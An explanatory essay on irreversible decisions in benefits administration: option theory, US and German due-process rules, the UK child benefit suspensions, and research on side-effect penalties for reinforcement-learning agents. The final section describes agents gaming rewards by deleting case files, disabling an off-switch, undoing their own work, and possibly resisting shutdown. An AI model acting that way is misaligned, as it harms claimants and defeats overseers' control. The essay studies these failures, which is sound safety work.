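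A check can miss some eligible claimants and still be worth waiting for. If it never clears an ineligible claimant, it needs to identify more than about 44% of the wrongly flagged people, because it then avoids more than 400 of the 900 in expected harm. An agency should test a check against a threshold like this before adding a month's delay to use it.

Fisher and Hanemann also assume that what the authority learns doesn't depend on whether it develops the land. That suits their example, since botanists learn about a wild plant by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. The assumption suits benefits less well because an agency can learn by acting. For example, a claimant who has ignored three letters may telephone on the day the money stops. This weakens the case for waiting, and learning through use is one reason to introduce a system in stages. But before stopping payments, the agency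 should find out whether a phone call or a visit would get the same answer.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

Sunstein observes that every act is irreversible if one describes it narrowly enough. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working will never get that afternoon back, and a five-year delay in drilling for oil means five years without the oil. Some permanent losses, such as losing a wisdom tooth, are also minor. Irreversibility alone is therefore a poor reason for caution. A loss calls for special precautions when it is both serious and very hard to repair, and delay can cause such losses just as action can.

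Suppose the agency's system flags a first claim for benefit instead of an existing award. Holding the money until someone has checked may leave the applicant with nothing to live on, even though it looks like the cautious course. If a month without money does 3,000 of lasting harm to an eligible applicant, holding the claim does 900 of harm on average, while paying during the check costs the agency 350 that it may never recover. These are the same figures as above, but for a new claim they mean that the agency should pay first. What counts as "waiting" depends on what happens to the person in the meantime, and an agency that postpones its decision may be taking the less reversible course. There is evidence that slow decisions cause harm, and it belongs with the cases where a reversible course is the wrong one.

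Environmental economists met the same difficulty in climate policy. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes two opposing considerations. Emissions may do permanent damage, which favours cutting them before the science is settled. Pollution-control equipment is a sunk cost, which favours waiting in case it turns out to be unnecessary. Sunstein concludes that the right choice depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on each side. Under this theory, an official should include both in the calculation, but there is no general rule for which will outweigh the other.

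The original result holds when the choice is all-or-nothing or when benefits rise linearly with the amount of development. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that it can fail when the decision is a matter of degree and benefits are not linear. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains his condition, which depends on how the marginal value of acting now varies with what the decision-maker later believes. The prospect of better information calls for less action today if that marginal value is concave in the later probabilities, and for more if it is convex.

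One of Epstein's examples is a firm that buys machines now and hires workers after it learns the price of its product. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm buys fewer machines than it would if it didn't expect to learn the price. If they can't, it may buy more. A benefits agency faces a similar choice when it decides how many reviewers to train. It can't recover the money it spends on training, but expecting to learn next month which flags are wrong can be a reason to spend it now, because that information is of little use if nobody is available to act on it.

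Narain and colleagues think economists have exaggerated the importance of the exceptions. They argue that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, that the usual preference for flexibility holds in most cases of practical interest, and that the two genuine violations they discuss are special. The dispute matters little for an agency deciding whether to stop a payment, because that choice is all or nothing.

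How harm grows with the amount withheld matters more if the agency can pay part of a benefit. Suppose suspending the full payment for a month during the check does 3,000 of lasting harm to an eligible claimant, but paying half keeps the landlord patient and limits the harm to 300. Suspending in full is then worth 3,250, waiting while paying in full 3,800, and paying half 3,885. If harm rose in proportion to the money withheld, the value of paying half would always be midway between the other two, so it could never be the best option.

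### Acting now with a way out

Option theory can also favour acting. In *An Options Approach to Agency Rulemaking*, the legal scholar Yoon-Ho Alex Lee (2013) applied it to agencies, which often can't find out how a rule will work without adopting it. He was responding to *Business Roundtable v. SEC*, a 2011 American court decision that seemed to demand more evidence than agencies could have before a rule took effect. Lee proposed that an agency commit in advance to repealing a rule that turns out badly, or to granting exemptions from it. The value of that option then adds to the rule's expected net benefit, and he thinks courts should defer to the agency more.

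In a hypothetical case, an agency is considering an AI system that is equally likely to gain 2 million or lose 3 million a year for five years. If the agency commits to the system for all five years, the expected loss is 2.5 million. If the authority to use it expires after one year unless the agency renews it, the agency keeps a good system for all five years but a bad one for only the first, and the expected gain is 3.5 million.

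Lee's 2023 post *The Stochastic Nature of Cost-Benefit Analysis* treats reversibility as a spectrum and argues that, other things equal, a reversible rule is preferable even if its expected value is lower. That is sound advice if the expected value leaves out the chance to repeal. An analyst who has already included that chance, as in the 3.5 million above, would count it twice by also favoring the reversible rule.

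Lee also argues that of two reversible policies with similar expected benefits, an agency should choose the one with the more variable results. If the yearly outcomes in the made-up case were instead a gain of 4 million or a loss of 5 million, the yearly average would not change. But the expected result with a one-year expiry would rise to 7.5 million, because the agency would get the larger gain for five years and the larger loss for only one.

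This would be dangerous advice for a system that decides people's benefits. The 5 million lost in a bad year may consist of benefits wrongly stopped, and ending the system wouldn't reverse those claimants' evictions. Another 15 million of lasting harm from a bad year would wipe out the expected gain. Lee (2023), in the *George Washington Law Review*, accepts the general point that an irreversible rule can't effectively expire, since its effects persist after repeal. An agency should therefore work out how much harm would outlast a failed first year before it counts the chance of a large success in a system's favour.

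Lee prefers sunset clauses, under which a rule lapses on a fixed date unless the agency adopts it again. In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave its head of enforcement a one-year power to open formal investigations, then reviewed how he had used it and made the change permanent. Eleven American states require sunset provisions in their agencies' rules. The drawback is that the people a rule affects can't plan around it if it may vanish in two years. Caseworkers and suppliers would face the same uncertainty if they didn't know whether a system would be renewed.

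An agency could instead promise to review the system later and withdraw it if necessary. Lee doubts that such promises work, because an agency that has spent money on a rule has little interest in reopening it, and the staff who administer it may want to keep their jobs. One study he cites found that federal agencies had often ignored a statutory duty to review their rules, although he notes that more recent work challenges this finding. Sunstein describes a related worry in a 1989 judgment by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who wrote of a "psychological instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". A sunset clause ends an AI system unless officials make the case for keeping it.

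## Deciding when a decision takes effect

A public body can make a decision on one day and carry it out on another. When an agency wrongly stops someone's benefit, much of the damage happens before an official finds the mistake. The agency can avoid a good deal of it by hearing from the claimant before stopping the payment. It can instead stop the payment first and repay anyone who proves eligible. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on whether the repayment comes too late to help, and courts have disagreed about this.

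### Two American cases about repayment

The US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City's procedure for ending welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's continued eligibility first discussed it with her. If a supervisor agreed with the caseworker, the city wrote to her and gave her seven days to ask a more senior official for a review. She could send that official a written statement but couldn't appear in person. If the official upheld the decision, the payments stopped immediately. She could then have a full hearing, and if she won, she received everything the city had withheld.

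New York already offered full repayment. The court held that this did not satisfy constitutional due process, because an eligible person might lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". It added that someone who has to spend her days finding food and rent will struggle to challenge the welfare bureaucracy, so the wait also makes the mistake less likely to be corrected. State rules promised a hearing within 10 working days and a decision within another 12, but officials did not meet these deadlines.

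The court required the state to hold a hearing before it stopped the payments. At the hearing, the recipient could speak to the decision-maker, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. The court accepted that the state would pay some ineligible people in the meantime and probably never get the money back. Justice Hugo Black objected in his dissent that the government would have to keep paying even people who had committed fraud. The majority thought the state could limit the expense by holding hearings promptly. The state could also skip the preliminary hearing and keep paying until the full one.

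Six years later the court reached the opposite result for disability benefits. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for a majority of six to two that the Social Security Administration could end George Eldridge's payments without first giving him a hearing of this kind. He set out three factors that American courts still use:

- the private interest that the official action affects
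- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much a further safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the money and work the safeguard would cost

In deciding whether to wait, the agency weighs roughly the lasting harm a decision could do, the error rate, how useful a check would be, and what would be lost by waiting another month.

On the first factor, Powell reasoned that a successful claimant receives full back pay and so loses only income during the wait. Disability benefits don't depend on financial need, so the claimant might have savings or a working spouse, and could apply for welfare if he became destitute. On the second, Powell thought that doctors' reports settled most disability cases and that doctors could explain themselves adequately in writing. On the third, he expected most recipients to ask for a hearing if their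 payments continued until the hearing was over, and he warned that the cost might eventually fall on deserving claimants.

Both programmes offered full back pay, so the cases depended on how people would manage until it arrived. The majority's reasoning in *Mathews* is open to doubt. The government itself said the wait for a decision after a hearing was more than a year. Justice William Brennan pointed out in his dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his family's furniture to repossession, and that he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. When deciding whether Eldridge could sue, Powell had accepted that Eldridge had a plausible claim to harm that back pay would not repair. But he held that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A benefits agency that reasons this way will overlook the 300 wrongly flagged claimants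 who can't pay their rent.

The court also had poor information about errors. The two sides offered reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of one group of appeals, and Powell gave these figures limited weight. An agency that uses an AI system to flag claimants can get better information by checking a random sample of the flags, including flags on people who would never appeal.

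In *Mathews*, Eldridge had filled in a questionnaire, received a tentative decision with reasons, and had the chance to see the evidence and reply in writing, all before his payments stopped, so the case does not support stopping a payment without warning.

### Suspensive effect and interim relief

Under section 80 of Germany's *Code of Administrative Court Procedure*, an objection or a court action to annul a decision normally has suspensive effect, so the authority may not carry out the decision while the challenge is pending. According to the *Legal Lexicon* of the law firm MTR Legal, this is meant to protect people from provisional disadvantages. If a city orders a homeowner to demolish her garage and she objects in time, the garage normally stays up while the dispute continues.

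The main exception for money is public charges, such as municipal taxes and fees. The person has to pay first and gets a refund if she wins. Paying first protects the revenue that public bodies depend on, and it is less harsh than demolishing a garage because the authority can return the money. The authority should still hold off collecting if there are serious doubts about whether the charge is lawful, or if paying would cause undue hardship that no overriding public interest requires.

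An authority can also order immediate enforcement in an individual case, but it generally has to explain in writing why the matter can't wait. The person affected can then ask a court to restore the suspensive effect. Visaguard, a law firm that handles migration cases, says the court considers the challenge's chance of success and the applicant's interest in remaining in the country.

Section 80 would not protect most people who lose a benefit in Germany. Separate social courts hear most of those disputes under another statute, which lets many cuts to existing benefits take effect even while they are being challenged. Suspending a decision also does little for someone whose first claim was refused, because it doesn't produce a payment. That person needs a court to order the authority to pay in the meantime.

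In the American federal courts and the courts of the European Union, a challenge does not usually stop a decision from taking effect. The challenger has to ask a judge for interim relief, a temporary order that pauses the decision. She must normally show that she has a good enough case and that she will suffer irreparable harm without the order. The judge also weighs the interests on the other side. Courts generally treat a loss of money as reparable, because a later payment can make up for it. A claimant who has lost her benefit may therefore have to prove that something worse will follow, such as eviction, and gather the evidence while she has no income.

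The rules differ in who bears the cost of a mistake during the wait.

| Rule | What happens during the wait | If the authority was wrong | If the authority was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing first, as for American welfare | Payment continues | The claimant keeps her income | The state has overpaid and may not recover the money |
| Written reply first and hearing later, as for American disability benefits | Payment stops | The claimant goes without until she gets back pay | The state has saved the money |
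| German suspensive effect | The decision is on hold if the person objects | Only people who didn't object are worse off | The public has waited for a lawful decision |
| German public charges | The person pays | She is out of pocket until the refund | The state already has the money |
| Interim relief for irreparable harm | The decision takes effect unless a judge pauses it | Anyone who can't prove such harm bears the loss | The authority loses time only if a judge granted a pause |

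These rules also affect an authority's incentive to review challenges quickly. If payments continue during a challenge, each month of delay costs the hypothetical agency 500 for every ineligible claimant who has objected, or 6,000 over a year. If payments stop, a slow review costs the agency almost nothing, since it owes the same arrears whenever the review ends and owes nothing to eligible people who give up. But suspensive effect also lets people with no case object just to keep the money coming, and AI has made a plausible objection very easy to write.

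### The UK child benefit suspensions

In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC, the UK tax authority, suspended child benefit payments before hearing from claimants. It sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office returned the names of those whose flight records suggested they had been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed some names after checking payroll and other records, then opened 3,656 enquiries and suspended payment in each. It told the National Audit Office that it took the same approach in similar small-scale exercises. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in incorrect payments and forecast that a full programme would save £14 for every £1 it cost.

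HMRC knew that it would suspend payments to some eligible families. Its assessment predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for them, which covers the paperwork but not the missing payments. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so an eight-week suspension would leave it about £360 short until HMRC repaid the money. Many families could manage without the money for two months. Child benefit is more like Eldridge's disability benefit than New York's welfare payments because it is not reserved for people in poverty, but some families rely on it for food and other essentials.

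Besides moving the payroll check, HMRC introduced its 14-page form for the larger rollout in August 2025 and sent it to people who had travelled to other European countries. The Home Office also searched five years of travel records instead of 12 months by mistake, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question a parent about an absence that had ended before the child was born. The data also included flights that people had booked but not taken.

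Because HMRC suspended payments before hearing from anyone, it learned about these faults mainly from families whose payments had already stopped. It realised something was wrong around mid-October, as calls increased. It then opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, and did not stop opening new ones until the end of the month. By then it had suspended payments to 23,794 families.

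Marks's July 2026 count of about 14,400 eligible families is 61% of the closed cases. Other published counts differ. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reported more than 17,000, an early figure that HMRC's later results replaced. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, gave more than 8,000, apparently leaving out the families that payroll checks had cleared.

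Even the July figures may change slightly. The number of families HMRC considered ineligible fell from about 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July, as some asked it to reconsider and sent more evidence. HMRC also ended payments to people who never replied, so the 9,300 may still include eligible families who didn't see the letter.

When HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026, it began writing to claimants before suspending payments. Claimants have a month to reply, and HMRC keeps paying them during that time. If they don't reply, it suspends the payment and allows another month before making a final decision. HMRC has also restored the initial payroll check, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and excluded people in Northern Ireland who travelled to the Republic of Ireland.

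By late July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650. It found nearly half of the claimants in the closed cases ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The higher rate may not mean better targeting, because the first cases to close can be misleading. In the first rollout, only 8% of the cases closed by the end of December had ended in a finding of ineligibility, because eligible people had good reason to reply quickly and HMRC took longer to decide against the others. HMRC expects the programme to save less than the £350 million it originally forecast, and is considering searching a longer period of travel records to make up some of the difference.

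In 2025, a month's notice would have cost HMRC little and could have given eligible families time to reply before they lost any income. If each of the 9,300 ineligible families had two children, paying them all for another month would have cost about £1.8 million at 2026–27 rates. That is roughly 3% of the savings from the first rollout, which HMRC put at about £60 million.

### The agency's three choices

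The benefits agency has 10,000 flags, of which about 3,000 are wrong. It could stop the payments at once, give notice and wait, or make its decisions now and delay their effect.

If the agency stops the payments at once, it gives claimants less warning than Eldridge had. That is hard to defend when the only evidence is a flag that is wrong 30% of the time. It would be reasonable if the agency had firm evidence, such as the claimant's own report that she was no longer eligible. An immediate stop can also prevent harm. The US Supreme Court noted in *Goldberg* that officials may seize food unfit for human use before holding a hearing, since people might eat it in the meantime. The closest case for a benefits agency is probably when a thief has redirected a claimant's payments to his own account. The agency should stop those payments immediately and pay the claimant some other way.

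If the agency gives 30 days' notice, it pays about 3.5 million to ineligible people during that month. If four out of five eligible claimants reply and the agency clears them before the month ends, it wrongly stops 600 payments instead of 3,000. But the 600 are likely to include the people least able to deal with a letter, so more than one in ten of them may be unable to pay the rent. The agency should use some of the month to telephone or visit people who haven't replied.

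Notice can also leave ineligible claimants worse off if the agency later asks for the money back. Each of the 7,000 could owe another 500 by the end of the month, and many may simply have misunderstood the rules. The letter should warn them that they may have to repay the money and let them ask for the payments to stop.

The third choice is to issue a formal decision today that takes effect in 30 days, and to keep paying anyone who objects until a reviewer has looked at the case. This is close to the German default. The agency doesn't need to write again to people who accept the decision, and everyone knows when the money will stop. It works poorly for unchecked flags, though, because 3,000 eligible people would be told they had lost their benefit, and any who did nothing would lose the whole award. It works better once a caseworker has examined the evidence. The agency could therefore send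 a notice when the system flags someone, and delay the effect of any decision a caseworker then makes against that person.

The delay should run from the day the claimant receives the decision. Eldridge's benefits were due to end two months after the month of his recovery, which officials judged to be May 1972. They told him in July and stopped paying after that month, so most of the delay had passed before he knew about the decision.

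The case system also has to delay every action that follows from the decision. If it changes the award's status to "ended" today and stores the real end date in another field, a housing department's software may read the status and ignore the date. The agency's own system might send the landlord a letter or register a debt. Before launch, an engineer can enter a test decision with a future date, file an objection against it and check that none of these actions occurs.

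## Training an agent to avoid irreversible side effects

Engineers can test a case system for known errors, such as premature letters and debts, but an AI agent that chooses its own actions may do damage that nobody anticipated. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to prevent this by penalizing agents for side effects. They have tested the idea mostly in simple games, and an agency that applied it to case files would face problems that don't arise in those games.

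### What the reward leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that gives each outcome a number, and training makes the agent more likely to take actions that lead to a high total. Suppose the benefits agency gives its agent one point for every flagged case it closes. The agent can close a case by checking the claimant's evidence, stopping the payment straight away, or deleting the file. If deletion takes the fewest steps, training will favour deletion. The reward doesn't include the claimant's rent or her right to appeal, so the agent will accept any loss to her in order to close a case slightly faster.

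*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the ideal reward into one part for the task and another for how the agent should treat everything else. Designers can usually write the task part, since they built the agent for that task. The other part would have to cover everything the agent should leave alone, which nobody can list in full. Omissions from it lead to side effects that would occur even if training found the best possible strategy for the reward as written. More training therefore doesn't prevent them, and it may help the agent find shortcuts that a less capable agent would have missed.

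Designers can correct a faulty reward once they see what goes wrong, but the correction won't undo damage the agent has already done. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) treat design as a repeated game in which designers specify a reward, the agent acts on it, and the designers correct it. They conclude that the agent should protect its ability to pursue the correct goal, even before anyone has specified that goal. Arrow and Fisher's argument about the redwood forest is the same, except that here the designers expect to learn what goal they should have specified.

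An outright ban on irreversible actions would be too strict. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that an agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, although it can cross a room without breaking a vase. They use a side-effect penalty instead, so that the agent may still take an irreversible step when the task is worth enough. At each step the agent receives

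task reward − β × (distance from the baseline).

The baseline is the state against which the designer measures side effects, and the weight β sets how much they count. The designer has to choose the distance measure, the baseline and the weight, and a bad choice of any of them can make the agent behave worse.

### Relative reachability

The simplest measure of distance is how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline. This measure gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. An agent that had already deleted one case file would receive no further penalty for deleting the other 9,999.

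Krakovna and colleagues instead compare how easily the agent can reach every possible state. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if x and y are the same state, and 0 if no route exists. Otherwise, in a predictable world, it is the discount raised to the power of the number of steps on the quickest route. With a discount of 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, and a state five steps away has 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Relative reachability gives the penalty

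average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Taking the larger of the difference and zero penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach without rewarding it for making them easier to reach.

Suppose a case file can be active, suspended, terminated or deleted. Moving from one state to another takes one step, except as follows. A terminated file takes five steps to become active again, because someone has to review it, and it must become active before it can be suspended. A deleted file can't change state. The baseline is an active file.

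| Current state | Reach active | Reach suspended | Reach terminated | Reach deleted | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Suspended | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.025 |
| Terminated | 0.590 | 0.531 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.195 |
| Deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.700 |

Terminating the file reduces the agent's ability to reach "active" by about 0.41 and its ability to reach "suspended" by about 0.37. Dividing the total of about 0.78 by the four states gives 0.195.

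The discount makes the penalty larger the longer an action takes to reverse. If reinstatement took 20 steps instead of five, the penalty for terminating would rise from 0.195 to 0.417. Without the discount, suspending and terminating would both have a penalty of zero, because the agent can eventually reach every state after either, and deleting would have a penalty of 0.75. An agency can only use the discount this way if it knows how long its reinstatements take, which HMRC did not.

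The weight β then determines what the agent does. Suppose terminating a file earns a task reward of 1 and suspending it earns 0.8. The agent terminates the file when β is 1, because terminating is then worth 0.805 and suspending 0.775. It suspends the file when β is 2, because terminating is then worth 0.611 and suspending 0.75. The choice changes at a β of about 1.18, and the method gives the engineer no basis for deciding whether β should be above or below that value.

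The formula also gives every state equal weight. The penalty for deletion is based on 2.8 in lost reachability, but 1.8 of that comes from no longer being able to suspend or terminate the file, which is no loss to the claimant. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights. If the agency counted only the ability to return to "active", the penalties would be 0.1 for suspending, 0.41 for terminating and 1 for deleting.

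### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability requires an estimate for every pair of states. That is easy for one file, but 10,000 files with four states each can form 4¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with more than 6,000 digits. An engineer could avoid this by calculating the penalty separately for each file, but would then miss effects that spread between files, such as a backlog.

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), compares the agent's ability to pursue goals instead of comparing states. The designer gives the agent a set of goals besides its task, and the agent learns to estimate how well it could pursue each one. AUP adds up how much an action would change these estimates compared with doing nothing. It divides that total by the sum of the estimates for doing nothing, multiplies the result by a weight, λ, and subtracts this penalty from the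 task reward.

For a case file, the other goals might be paying arrears, correcting an address and preparing papers for an appeal. Suppose the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Deleting the file would reduce all three scores to 0, so the deduction would be λ × 30/30 = λ. Suspending the payment might reduce only the arrears score, to 9, so the deduction would be λ × 1/30, or about 0.03λ.

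The other goals don't have to resemble the correct one. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one test five were enough. Their explanation is that the ability to pursue one goal tends to go with the ability to pursue others, so an action that wrecks something useful makes most of them harder to pursue.

Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP) penalizes increases as well as decreases in an agent's ability to pursue other goals. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes more able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage it. An agent in a public body might similarly gain options by getting access to another department's records.

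The drawback is that good changes also count as side effects. In the four-state example, the penalty for reinstating a wrongly terminated award is 0.025 when only decreases count, but about 0.22 when increases count too, the same as for terminating the award. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising every difference can obstruct desirable changes more than penalising only decreases does.

### Choosing the baseline

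An obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began work, but using it penalizes the agent for changes that other people make. If a caseworker lawfully terminates an award that was active that morning, the agent can reduce its penalty by reinstating the award or by preventing the caseworker from terminating it.

The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. Changes that others would have made anyway no longer count against the agent, but it can now gain by undoing its own work. Suppose its task is to reinstate a wrongly terminated award. The award would have stayed terminated if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized at every step while the award is active. Once it has collected the task reward, it does better by terminating the award again.

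Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it. But this also removes the agent's incentive to prevent or repair damage from its earlier actions. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it, but the agent already received the penalty for the broken vase when it opened the door, and closing the door doesn't remove that penalty. Similarly, an agent that sends a landlord a letter with the wrong figure would have no incentive to send a correction.

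Stepwise inaction also ignores damage that would happen by default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. In a benefits agency, the default may be that payment stops automatically 30 days after a letter. An agent would receive no penalty for letting this happen, but may receive one for keeping the payment going, because that changes the default outcome.

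Detecting delayed harm under this baseline requires a forecast. A letter to a landlord may change little on the day it is sent, so a comparison at the next step would miss an eviction two months later. Both teams therefore simulate what would follow if the agent acted once and then did nothing, and compare that with doing nothing throughout. In one of Turner and colleagues' calculations, an agent disables an off-switch one step before the shutdown. With their usual discount of 0.996, the penalty would be 1 without a forecast, although the full effect is 250.

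Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field still needs a baseline that discourages an agent from undoing its task but encourages it to clean up. One proposal is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays finished. They object that this would give the agent a reason to resist being switched off, and that a large enough reward might lead it to ignore other damage.

### Tests in gridworlds and SafeLife

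Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested these penalties on small agents that learned each game from scratch. Krakovna and colleagues used gridworlds, boards of squares that an agent moves around. For each combination of baseline and distance measure, they trained an agent for 10,000 rounds and averaged 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant the undesired one.

In two gridworlds, agents given a side-effect penalty with a badly chosen baseline scored worse than agents with no penalty. In the first, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt to a customer while the agent walks to a goal. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state, because they took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. In the second, the agent earned its reward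 by rescuing a vase from a belt. It scored 0.98 with no penalty but 0 with discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline, because it put the vase back on the belt to break.

The penalties did help in a third gridworld, where the quickest route to the goal permanently pushed a box into a corner. The agent scored 0 without a penalty and close to 1 with either relative reachability or attainable utility. However, the researchers chose the penalty weight, β, for each game by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one with the best score. That score measured the true preferences, which were hidden from the agent. The results show that a suitable weight exists, but an agency would have to find it without the hidden score.

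Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, and stopping a pallet that was already on its way to someone. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) with stepwise inaction and forecasts passed all five tests. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed the off-switch and vase tests, and a standard agent failed the crate, person and off-switch tests. The successful AUP agent had a perfect model of each game, but no agency has a perfect model of its claimants. An AUP agent without a model disabled the off-switch.

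*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Small disturbances can spread a long way. The agent earns points for building patterns or removing red cells, but its reward does not depend on what happens to the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there if the agent had never acted.

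In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) ran AUP on four SafeLife tasks with billions of possible states. They let the agent explore at random, trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, and used that number as the agent's only goal besides the task. They then compared this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

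| SafeLife task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The study also tested a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. This penalty prevented side effects well in the three static tasks, and did so better than AUP in two of them, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, that agent usually wandered and earned nothing. The random task most closely resembles a benefits caseload, which changes constantly for reasons unrelated to any one agent, so AUP's result there is encouraging.

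Turner and colleagues mostly tested the agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to rise as they added levels. They couldn't explain why using four or eight other goals worked worse than using one. When they set the penalty weight too high, the agent stopped moving. They advised developers not to "blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty".

### Learning reversibility from past cases

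All of these penalties require a way to work out what the agent could still do after an action. Another approach is to learn reversibility from records of what happened. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) trained a function to increase as time passes. States that tend to come later, such as those with more broken vases, get higher values, and the agent is penalized for moves that raise the value.

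In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues trained a model to put pairs of events in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, an irreversible step probably separates them, but if the order varies, the agent can probably go back. People don't have to label actions as reversible, because the records already contain the order of events.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) measures an action's reversibility by comparing when the states before and after it occur. Across every pair of moments at which the two states occur in the same history, the measure is the share in which the "after" state comes later. A share near 1 suggests that the action is irreversible, and a share near 0.5 suggests that it is reversible.

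For case files, the measure depends on the agency's past behavior. Suppose the agency has suspended 100 active files and later reinstated 60 of them. "Suspended" follows "active" 100 times and "active" follows "suspended" 60 times, so the share is 100 ÷ 160, or 0.625. If it had reinstated only ten, the share would be about 0.91. The software could reverse a suspension equally well in either scenario. The higher figure might mean that reinstatement is difficult, that most of the suspensions were correct, or that eligible claimants gave up.

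Rahaman and colleagues illustrated this difficulty with kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. A model trained only on data from a kintsugi workshop might learn that vases tend to become whole. The researchers used data from random actions to avoid the problem, but a benefits agency can't suspend people's payments at random to train a model.

The order of administrative steps can also mislead the model. An agency always registers a claim before paying it, but this doesn't make the payment irreversible. If the model compares only events a few weeks apart, it will miss an eviction five months after a suspension.

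The estimates may still help an agency decide when to involve a person. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to check whether an agent's current state is irreversible. An agency would want to check earlier, before the action is taken. It could send actions that are unusual or seem irreversible to a caseworker, without treating a low score as proof that an action is safe.

### Applying the penalties to case files

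Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that these measures of impact work only in fairly simple settings such as gridworlds, because they depend on observing the state of the world. He notes that there has been little research on settings where the agent sees only part of that state. A benefits agency sees its own records, but usually not a claimant's savings or how long her landlord will wait for the rent.

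The missing information can reverse the result. Without discounting, suspending the four-state file has a penalty of zero. Recording whether the claimant still has her home makes eight states. If the suspension leads to an eviction that nobody can reverse, all eight states are reachable from an active file with the home intact, but only the four without the home are reachable after the eviction, so the penalty is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. The same action has no penalty in the four-state version only because the designer left out whether the claimant still has her home.

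AUP has a related weakness, since it measures what the agent could still do. An eviction doesn't make it harder for an agent to correct addresses or prepare appeal papers, so AUP wouldn't penalize an eviction if it used only those goals. Turner and colleagues speculate that a few goals related to the task could be enough when the agent can't see everything. An agency could add "keep the claimant housed" as a goal, but the agent would need housing data to estimate how well it could pursue it.

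Tracking more data can make the penalty too strict. Lindner and colleagues explain that where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, a penalty may treat every ordinary action as a major disturbance, so the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight until the agent acts again, the agent may also cause real damage. In a benefits agency, every letter leads to phone calls, visits and changed plans. A record with four states doesn't show the eviction, but if the record tracks everything a claimant does, the penalty may make it impossible to send her a letter.

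The penalties also rest on the assumption that the current state is worth protecting. This is reasonable for a tidy room that someone has arranged to suit its occupants, but not for a caseload that already contains mistakes, such as the underpaid unemployment claims in Canada. An agent with a strong penalty might leave those claimants underpaid, because correcting their awards would count as a change.

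Doing nothing may be unlawful. Under a stepwise inaction baseline, an agent that let New York's deadline for a welfare hearing pass would receive no penalty, even though the state would have broken its own rule. Lindner and colleagues say that designers could replace inaction with a course of action that experts know to be safe, although this takes time and isn't always feasible. For a benefits agency, that might be the lawful procedure for the type of case, including its deadlines. The harm that delay causes to people waiting needs separate attention.

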